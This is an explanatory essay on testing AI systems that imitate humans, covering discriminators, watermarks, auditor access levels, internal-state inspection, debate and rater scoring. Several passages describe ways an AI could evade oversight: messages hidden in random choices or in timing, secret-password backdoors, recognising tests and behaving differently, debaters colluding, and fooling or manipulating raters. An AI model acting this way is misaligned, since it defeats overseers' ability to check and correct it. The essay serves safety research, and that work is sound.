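When the imitator of the expense clerk approves a claim that it had a 90% chance of approving, the decision carries only 0.15 bits of information. That leaves almost no room for a watermark in a single decision, but a thousand decisions with the same odds carry about 470 bits on average.

This gives a developer some defenses that don't require detecting anything. The developer can have the imitator make fewer random choices, or have it supply only the probabilities and let a separate, trusted program choose. Christ and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that no undetectable watermark can survive every attempt to remove it. A tester who can't find a hidden message may still be able to destroy it, for example by having another program reword the text, although she can't check whether this worked.

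### What each level of access costs

A tester without the secret might do better by examining the imitator. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a medical board audits a program that predicts survival. They worked out how large such a program may have to be to pass tests at each of their four levels of access. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries each test makes, d is the number of bits in a patient's file, and c is a constant that may differ between rows.

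| What the board has | Size of program that can always pass |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | c × s/ε² |
| The program's prediction for each file as well | c × s/ε² |
| Answers to q queries about other patients | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| The program's code, with tests that may grow with its length | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

Seeing the predictions makes the tests stronger with little extra computation. Suppose the clerk approves half of all expense claims. Her imitator gives half the claims a 90% chance of approval and the rest a 10% chance, and this split is unrelated to her decisions. If a tester can't compute which half a claim belongs to, the imitator's decisions look as random as the clerk's. A tester who sees the probabilities can check whether each decision is the one with the higher probability. This is true of 90% of the imitator's decisions and 50% of the clerk's, so the test has an advantage of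 0.4.

Dwork and colleagues connect these two levels to standards from fairness research. Passing tests that use only files and outcomes roughly means that the predictions are right on average in every group of patients the tests can pick out. If the tests also use the predictions, each stated probability must be accurate within every such group.

The program grows much faster when the tester can query it. Each correction adds a successful test to the program, and that test may query the program as it was before the correction, so the new version has to contain a copy of the old one for every query. With ten queries per test, each correction makes the program about ten times larger, and the 24 corrections that ε = 0.1 may require could make it about 10^24 times the size of a test. Without queries, a factor of 50 was enough. When the tester can read the program's code, the program grows even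 faster, as with the supersimulators.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a tester can use the imitator's own answers to check problems that the tester couldn't solve alone. For example, a demonstrator might be given 200 fifty-digit numbers and a target, and always be able to say whether the number of ways to reach the target by adding some of them is odd or even. Standard methods take something like 2^100 steps to do this. But every way of reaching the target either uses the last number or leaves it out, so the tester can ask the imitator two questions about the first 199 numbers, one with the original target and one with the last number subtracted from it. The answer to the original question is "odd" exactly when these two answers differ.

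If the imitator is right about lists of 199 numbers, this test exposes any mistakes about lists of 200. A similar test covers lists of 199, and so on down to lists of one number, which the tester can check without help. Each test makes only two queries and compares a few bits, but an imitator that passes all of them must solve the whole problem. Without queries, a tester might not be able to tell the demonstrator's answers from coin tosses.

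Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, but they also have to deal with errors, because an imitator only has to be right most of the time and its mistakes on short problems could spoil the checks on longer ones. They therefore use problems where a tester can recover the right answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

One of these problems is to count the groups of k people in a network who all know each other. Assuming that no method is much faster than the known ones, Dwork and colleagues construct tests that take about d³ steps and make about d queries. A program that passes them to within ε = 1/(100k) needs a running time that grows roughly as d^(αk), for some fixed α above 0. As k increases, the program has to become slower, while the tests still take about d³ steps. Passing the tests is then almost as hard as computing the real outcomes.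 Dwork and colleagues also prove a weaker version of the result under the milder assumption that some problems solvable with modest memory have no fast solution.

Dwork and colleagues take this as support for the view that auditors should at least be able to query the programs that courts in the United States often use to predict a defendant's risk. Records of past predictions allow only much weaker tests. The same argument applies to anyone who has to check an imitator from outside the company that trained it.

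A tester with full access to the code may still not find what is wrong. When no fast program can sort the patients, a board could take only seconds to read the program that predicts a 50% chance for everyone and still be unable to show that its predictions are inaccurate, because the code doesn't contain the information needed to sort the patients. Dwork and colleagues accept that a developer can therefore end up with an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

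### Reading how the imitator chose its action

In the number example, the tester uses abilities that the imitator has and it lacks. This suggests a more ambitious argument, that a tester needs only to be as capable as the imitator, not far more powerful, if it can see the imitator's internal states (the numbers its network computes on the way to an action).

If the imitator arrives at a harmful plan, it must have computed that plan internally. Noticing the plan, and that the person would never follow it, should be no harder than coming up with it. For example, the accountant's imitator might compute that a payment will end up in a thief's account. That forecast may take a trillion operations, but a test that can find it among the imitator's internal states only needs to compare it with the client's instructions.

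A tester can detect crude plans without seeing internal states. Suppose the imitated person works in an AI laboratory and could take it over by force, but never has. A simple test is enough to judge that she wouldn't do so tomorrow, although a trained discriminator would have to make this judgment about a situation unlike any in its data. Internal states matter for subtler plans, whose individual steps look normal.

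A skeptic can accept this as a thought experiment and still doubt that developers will have such an idealized discriminator when they need one. People may build systems that imitate humans long before such a discriminator becomes possible, if it ever does. The skeptic can add that training tends to favor simple programs, and a program that plans may be simpler than a long table of the person's responses. Real imitators might then learn to plan while real discriminators are still too weak to follow the plans.

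The argument can also fail when the discriminator is as capable as promised, because equal capability is not enough if the discriminator can't see the internal states. A teacher can set a factoring exercise by multiplying primes that an equally capable reader can't recover from the product. A planner can likewise start from the result it wants and work backwards to an action that looks innocent.

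The internal states may contain no plan for the tester to find. Training can reinforce a harmful habit because it scored well, without the network ever computing why it works. The tester would then have to work out the habit's consequences from scratch. The tester also has to consider every way behavior could go wrong, because overlooking one is enough to let a harmful imitator pass.

The greatest difficulty may be understanding what the network computes. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers an AI system, the overseer, that rewards another system for its actions, much as a discriminator rewards an imitator. The rewards work as intended only if the overseer can judge each action as well as the system that chose it can, which is hard even when the overseer is smarter. If the weaker system has information about an action that the overseer lacks, it can earn a high reward for something the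 overseer would reject if it had that information.

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the other system's thought processes. *Informed oversight* argues that the overseer must then understand something about how that system's mind is organized, and that a solution that assumes less would be better. Another proposal is to reward the system for choosing its actions in a provably random way. This would help with signals hidden in random choices, but it doesn't seem to help with very different problems.

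Internal states also cause trouble for the definition of a distinguisher. Take a perfect imitator of the office manager, and give the test each reply together with the coin tosses the imitator made on that occasion. The test reruns the imitator with the same coin tosses and outputs 1 if it gets the same reply. This always happens with the imitator's replies. The manager writes hers independently, so they match with probability

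0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.34

The test has an advantage of 0.66 even against a flawless imitator. A comment in *A possible training procedure for human imitators* raises this objection to showing a discriminator the generator's state, which would make the two sources trivial to tell apart. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the test the same program in both cases, without a record of the coin tosses that produced a particular outcome.

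A better use of the internal states is to estimate how harmful an action is, whoever chose it. The tester can run the imitator's network on the accountant's real payments as well as the imitator's own, and read the forecast in both cases. This is a test for harm, and a perfect imitator would still pass it.

Testers of present AI systems have some such access. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers monitor what models do, read the reasoning they write out before answering, run behavioral evaluations and probe internal activations. It warns that these methods depend on features of today's systems that may not last, and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, current monitoring would become much weaker if future models reasoned in hidden internal states instead of text.

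### Testers that choose the situations

The discriminator in a GAN receives finished outputs, while the judge in Turing's game asks questions. A guarantee that holds against testers who only read outputs may fail against a user who can ask questions. Christ and colleagues mention another watermarking project that apparently promised indistinguishability only as long as nobody saw two texts with a long passage in common. A person who reads unrelated texts may never see such a pair, but a user can choose prompts that make the model repeat itself. Christ and colleagues therefore required their own watermark to stay undetectable whatever prompts the user chooses.

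*Generalizing GANs* (Groß, Gu and colleagues, 2017) measured what a discriminator gains from controlling the situation. In the first experiment, the discriminator watched the speed of a simulated animal that responds to a low or high stimulus. The animal has four internal states, each with its own speed. A high stimulus moves it from the first state to the second with a probability of 10% per step. The stimulus must then switch to low at once, or the animal falls back. Reaching the third and fourth states takes more switches of the same kind.

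The discriminators were small recurrent networks with five hidden neurons, which evolved over 1,000 generations in competition with models of the animal. Each trial lasted 100 steps. In one version, the discriminator controlled the stimulus. In two others, the stimulus switched at random with a 10% probability at each step, so it usually failed to switch in time to keep the animal in a new state. Only the version in which the discriminator controlled the stimulus led to models that accurately matched the animal on all five unknown quantities (three speeds and two probabilities).

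One of the discriminators switched the stimulus back and forth until the animal's speed changed, held it constant until the speed changed again, and then switched once more. It didn't need to search through the 2^100 possible sequences of stimuli, because each change in speed showed that it had made progress.

The second experiment simulated a small wheeled robot that had no information about where its eight distance sensors were or which way they pointed. The discriminator drove the robot among nine movable obstacles for ten seconds and read the sensors, then decided whether the readings came from the real arrangement or a modeled one. Again, the estimates of the sensors' directions were accurate only when the discriminator controlled the robot. No version accurately estimated the sensors' distances from the robot's center.

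Groß and colleagues then tested the best discriminator from each of the 20 runs with and without control of the robot. The discriminators were right in 69.45% of 2,000 trials when they controlled the robot, but in only 58.60% when it repeated movements from the earlier trials regardless of its current sensor readings. Their advantage fell from about 0.39 to 0.17, although the networks were no smaller. The comparison is somewhat unfair to passive testing because these discriminators had evolved to control the robot, but the passive versions of the experiment also suggest that control helps.

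A tester with this kind of control could send the accountant's imitator a thousand urgent requests for money instead of waiting for the few that arrive by chance. She could also change one detail at a time to find out when the imitator stops phoning to check. But she needs to know what the accountant would do in the same situations, and the accountant has limited time and patience for such tests.

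The tests must also treat the human and the imitator alike. Groß and colleagues warn that if the real data come from physical objects and the model's data from a simulation, discriminators may learn to detect that difference instead of errors in the model. Similarly, a test could pick out the human accountant only because she takes lunch breaks.

Interaction helps much less when the tester can't tell whether they are getting closer to finding a hidden behavior. Suppose an imitator behaves normally except when a message contains a secret 128-bit password. A tester who tries a billion passwords has about a 3 × 10^−30 chance of finding it, and the wrong guesses give no hint of the right one. An imitator may also recognize the test and behave differently. UK AISI reports that frontier models are increasingly able to do this. The tester then learns how the imitator acts when it detects a test,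 which may differ from how it acts in ordinary use.

### Testers with help from a stronger system

A tester who can't find a flaw may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. The idea of pointing out flaws to the tester in adversarial training goes back at least to 2016, when Taylor wrote *Generative adversarial models, informed by arguments*, which appears on LessWrong's *GAN* page.

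The poison tank shows how much a helper can add. If a helper supplies the seed, the tester can check a string with one run of the generator instead of up to 2^50. She doesn't have to trust the helper, because a wrong seed fails the check. A string of real coin tosses almost certainly has no seed, so no helper, however clever or dishonest, can make her mistake it for the generator's output, and her advantage is nearly 1.

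The helper must be able to find the seed, either because it has more computing power or because it can see the imitator's internal states. It must also be willing to reveal the seed. If the helper says nothing, the tester learns little, because the helper may have failed to find the seed or may be hiding it to protect the imitator.

For many harmful actions, there is nothing like a seed that would settle the question in one step. One approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version in which the debaters are more knowledgeable or more skilled than the human judge. Reinforcement learning rewards each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater who argued for it gets a small reward and its opponent gets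 a small penalty. The debaters can present evidence, which is meant to stop them from winning with invented claims.

The problem with the 200 numbers shows why an opponent can be so useful. Suppose a helper claims that the number of ways to reach the target is odd, and the tester can't work it out herself. The helper must also answer the two shorter questions, and those answers together must imply the claim. If the claim is false, at least one of the answers is false too, and the opponent picks out a false one. The helper then has to defend that answer in the same way. After 200 rounds no numbers are left, and the tester only has to check whether the remaining target is zero. She has used a few hundred simple comparisons to catch a false claim about a problem that would take something like 2^100 steps to solve.

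This works only if the opponent knows which of the two answers is false. If neither debater can solve the problem, a false claim may survive every round. Two copies of the same system could also agree not to expose each other, and the tester would see a debate in which neither found an error. Arguments about payments and people are also harder than arithmetic to break into steps. A debater can point the judge to a public register that shows which company an account belongs to, but the judge may still have to decide for herself whether the client would have objected to the payment.

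## What happens when no imitator can pass the tests?

Queries, access to internal states and debates between AI systems help a tester catch more flaws, so in effect they add tests to F. A larger F gives a stronger guarantee for any imitator that passes all its tests. But an imitator may be unable to pass some of the added tests, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

In Taylor's Sudoku example on Arbital, people always solve the puzzle and the imitator can't. Finding the solution can take a long search, but to check a finished grid, a tester only has to confirm that it keeps the printed digits and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. If the imitator never solves the puzzle, this test has an advantage of 1, so the F-distance is 1 whether the imitator writes a grid with two digits swapped, a blank page or a threatening letter.

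Under the harm-test bound, the imitator's rate of harm can exceed the person's by up to the F-distance, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. Even an occasional failure weakens the bound for every harm. If 2% of the requests an assistant receives are Sudoku puzzles, the F-distance is at least 0.02, so the bound can't rule out 20,000 extra thefts in a million actions.

A developer can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each test, such as 0.02 for puzzles and 10^−8 for theft. The bound on theft then depends only on the limit for the theft test. But training still has to select among imitators that each fail at least one test, and the usual measures of closeness to human behavior can favor a bad one.

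### The robot that can only stack slowly

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds. The person succeeds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs about 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would prefer a robot that stacks them slowly to one that always fails, but Christiano points out that many natural measures rank the second robot higher. He gives only the percentages and times, but the figures below follow from them.

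| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from robot to person | ln 20, or about 3.0 | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of the test "were the blocks stacked?" | 0.95 | 0 |

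The divergence from robot to person is infinite for the slow robot because the person never stacks slowly. Log loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which is infinite for both robots because neither stacks quickly. We can make it finite by giving fast stacking a tiny, fixed probability in the robot's model. The person's records contain no slow stacks, so the loss is then lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing.

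Christiano also claims that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. The total variation distance doesn't support this, because it is the same for both robots. A test that outputs 1 on a fast stack has an advantage of 0.95 against either of them, and no test does better. Over s trials, the only series of results that either robot and the person could both produce is s failures, so the best test has an advantage of 1 − 0.05^s against either robot. By this measure, a robot that always stacked slowly would be the easiest to distinguish from the person, with a distance of 1.

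His claim does hold for the original form of GAN training, which reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A perfect discriminator identifies every slow stack as the robot's, but a collapse might have come from the person. The divergence falls steadily as the robot fails more often, so this training would teach the robot to fail every time.

Only the last measure in the table favors the slow robot, which is the one that does the job. If we add a speed test to that measure's class of tests, the F-distance becomes 0.95 for both robots and no longer favors either.

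### Imitators that fall short for other reasons

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy their demonstrator. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to recognize hand gestures at an intersection, and a humanoid robot's body doesn't move exactly like a person's. More data and computation don't remove this kind of error.

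A learner can still provably come fairly close to the best imitator available to it. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, the learner's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most six times the smallest total variation distance between the demonstrator and any available imitator, plus sampling error. This bound is informative only when that distance is below 1/6, and for the block-stacking robot it is 0.95. The method also has to compare every pair of candidate imitators, which isn't feasible for neural networks. Without further assumptions, no method can always avoid a search that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner can query how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards.

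*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds a similar difficulty for language models. When no model in the family matches the source, a model trained to predict the next word can do worse than the best one in the family by a factor that grows with the length of the text. According to the paper, efficient methods are unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

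An imitator may also lack information that the demonstrator used. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a demonstrator "inimitable", because the imitator can learn only the average of the demonstrator's actions. Suppose the accountant phones the client about every suspicious invoice and pays the 90% that turn out to be genuine. An imitator that can't make phone calls learns to pay each suspicious invoice with 90% probability, so it pays nine out of ten forgeries.

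The imitator would do better to hand these invoices to a person. But the accountant never does that, so a test could detect the imitator by its handoffs, just as a test could detect the robot by its slow stacking. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops imitators that can stop and hand over to a person, including for demonstrators that no available imitator matches. It measures the mismatch by the chance that the best available imitator departs from the demonstrator at some point in a run. Over a long run, that chance can be large even when individual errors are rare.

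### Leaving a test out

The block-stacking example suggests that a developer should sometimes leave out a test because the difference it detects doesn't matter. Robotics researchers already do this. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to lift a red block. The discriminator compared camera images of the robot with images from 100 human demonstrations. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table, the discriminator learned to recognize the demonstrations by memorizing where the blocks started. The robot couldn't control the starting positions, so it couldn't pass however well it lifted the red block. It earned a reward of about 30 out of 200.

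Żołna and colleagues then trained the discriminator not to distinguish the human's runs from the robot's by their first ten images. The arm has hardly begun the task in those images, so any differences in them should be irrelevant to how well the robot lifts. With this change, the reward rose to about 180. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes the same problem with a simulated cheetah whose training images had a different background from the expert's. A discriminator that used the background almost always identified the learner, so the learner got hardly any useful feedback. When the discriminator used only the cheetah's body, it gave the learner a probability close to 0.5 of being the expert.

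Żołna and colleagues had good evidence that the memorized positions were irrelevant. When they collected 25 more human demonstrations, the ordinary discriminator classified them as the robot's. The test had therefore learned to recognize 100 particular recordings instead of human behavior. Any developer can check a trained test by running it on new examples from the demonstrator.

This check doesn't help with real differences. In another experiment, the arm in the demonstrations had a gripper of a different color. New demonstrations would have that color too, so someone has to decide that color doesn't matter. That decision is easy, but whether stacking speed matters depends on the job. Ten seconds may be fine in a warehouse but too slow on an assembly line.

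An imitator can also send messages through the time it takes. If it takes either 10 or 11 seconds over each job, it can send one bit per job to anyone who times it. If the developer leaves out every test that depends on time, no remaining test can detect the message. It is safer to leave out only the test for whether the job took more than a few seconds, and to keep tests for patterns in the times.

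Espinosa-Dice and colleagues make the choice of tests explicit by listing the reward functions that might matter. For driving, the list might include staying near the center of the lane and obeying the speed limit. They measure how much reward the learner loses at the demonstrator's states because it can't take the best action there, using whichever function on the list makes this loss largest. The learner doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's actions, so a robot that stacks slowly loses nothing if the only reward is for a finished pile. If the worst-case loss is small, an efficient method can keep the learner's total shortfall in reward roughly proportional to the number of steps.

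jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, considers matching only some features of a person's behavior, such as the mean and variance of the numbers she writes down. Suppose a shop manager orders either 0 or 100 boxes, each half the time. A bell curve with the same mean and variance produces a negative order about 16% of the time. A shop would notice that, but other departures from human behavior could be harder to spot. jessicat warns that the safety of such an imitator is unclear, because it may be acting dangerously wherever it doesn't do the task as a person would.

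There is still a good reason to leave tests out. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that imitating an engineer who designs a jet engine may require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than how to design the engine. They also describe the mistake of testing too little. A discriminator that understands grammar but not content trains the imitator to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

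The main argument for a large class of tests was that it covers harms nobody has listed. To leave a test out safely, a developer has to know that no such harm depends on the difference it detects. This is plausible for the color of a gripper, but much less plausible for the time an accountant spends on an invoice, because a quick payment may mean that she skipped a check.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano has proposed another solution, in which the person changes how he does the task so that the AI system can imitate him. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players. Hugh is a person who can do the task, Arthur is the AI system that learns to imitate him, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the discriminator. Each round goes as follows:

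1. Hugh does the task. He must succeed, but he does it in the way that Eva is most likely to mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur produces the output that Eva is most likely to mistake for Hugh's. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is.
3. Eva guesses which output came from whom, and all three learn from the result.

In the block-stacking example, Eva at first recognizes Hugh by his speed. Hugh responds by taking ten seconds, so speed is no longer a clue, but Eva can still recognize Arthur if his pile collapses more often than Hugh's. Arthur's best response is to stack the blocks slowly, as Hugh wanted.

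For this to work, Hugh has to understand which of his actions identify him as human. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which people sometimes collect a star and the AI player can't learn to. If Eva decides that any player who collects a star is human, the AI player may spend its time trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could match a person's score in other ways. Hugh can look at Eva's rule, stop collecting stars and let Eva learn a new rule. The rule is easy to read if it is a weighted sum of a few features. If it is a large neural network, Hugh might need explanations from Eva or have to find out by trial and error what makes him look human.

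Christiano's definition of what Hugh and Arthur can jointly achieve depends on Eva. Her verdicts divide the ways of doing a task into a set H, which she attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which she attributes to Arthur. The game is stuck if Hugh can't learn any of the ways in A and Arthur can't learn any of the ways in H. If Eva can't learn a division that leaves the game stuck, the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task.

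To see why this is the right condition, suppose Arthur never learns the task. Eva can then tell him from Hugh, because Hugh always succeeds and Christiano assumes that she can tell success from failure. Her verdicts must then divide the ways of succeeding into two groups, one for each player, so that neither player can succeed in a way that belongs to the other's group.

The intersection can be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection can't move at all. It could move if Eva couldn't distinguish walking from crawling, so the choice of tests matters here too. Christiano hopes to extend the method to harder tasks by having other AI systems help Hugh, but he is unsure how often that would work.

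*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) uses a similar idea when the teacher is also an AI system. For example, the teacher might know the exact distance to every obstacle, while the student sees only camera images. Training rewards the teacher for doing the task and penalizes it when its actions differ from the student's, so the teacher learns behavior the student can copy. A human teacher would have to make these adjustments themselves, which takes much more work.

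Christiano thinks meeting halfway is unlikely to produce a carefully planned catastrophe, because only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Arthur's training rewards it only for fooling Eva. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize that an action would have catastrophic consequences, she can infer that it is probably Arthur's. Arthur then has an incentive to avoid such actions, and the developer can block any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's. But all of this depends on Eva recognizing the catastrophe. If she can't, her verdicts give Arthur no reason to avoid it.

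The result also depends on how the task is defined. Suppose Hugh is an accountant who phones clients about suspicious invoices, and Arthur can't make phone calls. If the task is simply to pay invoices, Hugh can look more like Arthur by no longer phoning, and Arthur then learns from someone who skips the check. If the task is to pay only genuine invoices, Hugh has to find another check that Arthur can also do, such as writing to the client. But Eva must then be able to tell when a payment went to a forger, or Arthur can win without checking anything.

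### Maximizing a rater's score

*Against mimicry* also suggests giving up on an exact match and training the system to maximize a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. A slow stack would get nearly full marks and a collapse would get none, so the robot would learn to stack slowly. Christiano calls this a sensible response, but he wants to avoid some of the problems with maximization.

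One risk is that the system learns to fool the rater. Christiano expects practical AI systems to be very strong in some respects and worse than people in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user without being able to imitate him. Taylor and colleagues add that some bad actions are easier to do than to detect. For example, a system that writes novels could copy an obscure book and reword it. To discover this, the rater might have to compare the novel with every book the system could have copied. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which criticizes Christiano's proposals, considers an AI system that invents new nanotechnology. Its human supervisor can't rate a plan if he doesn't understand the terms in it.

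Matching a score is safer in this respect than maximizing it. Suppose the accountant's work gets an average of 8 out of 10. If that score is one of the tests in F, an imitator that averages 9.9 differs from her as much as one that averages 6.1, so training doesn't reward it for impressing the rater more than she does. A system trained to maximize the score is rewarded for every increase, including any that comes from the rater's mistakes. A developer could remove the reward for exceeding 8 by counting every higher score as an 8, but the system might still find it easier to reach 8 by deceiving the rater than by doing the work.
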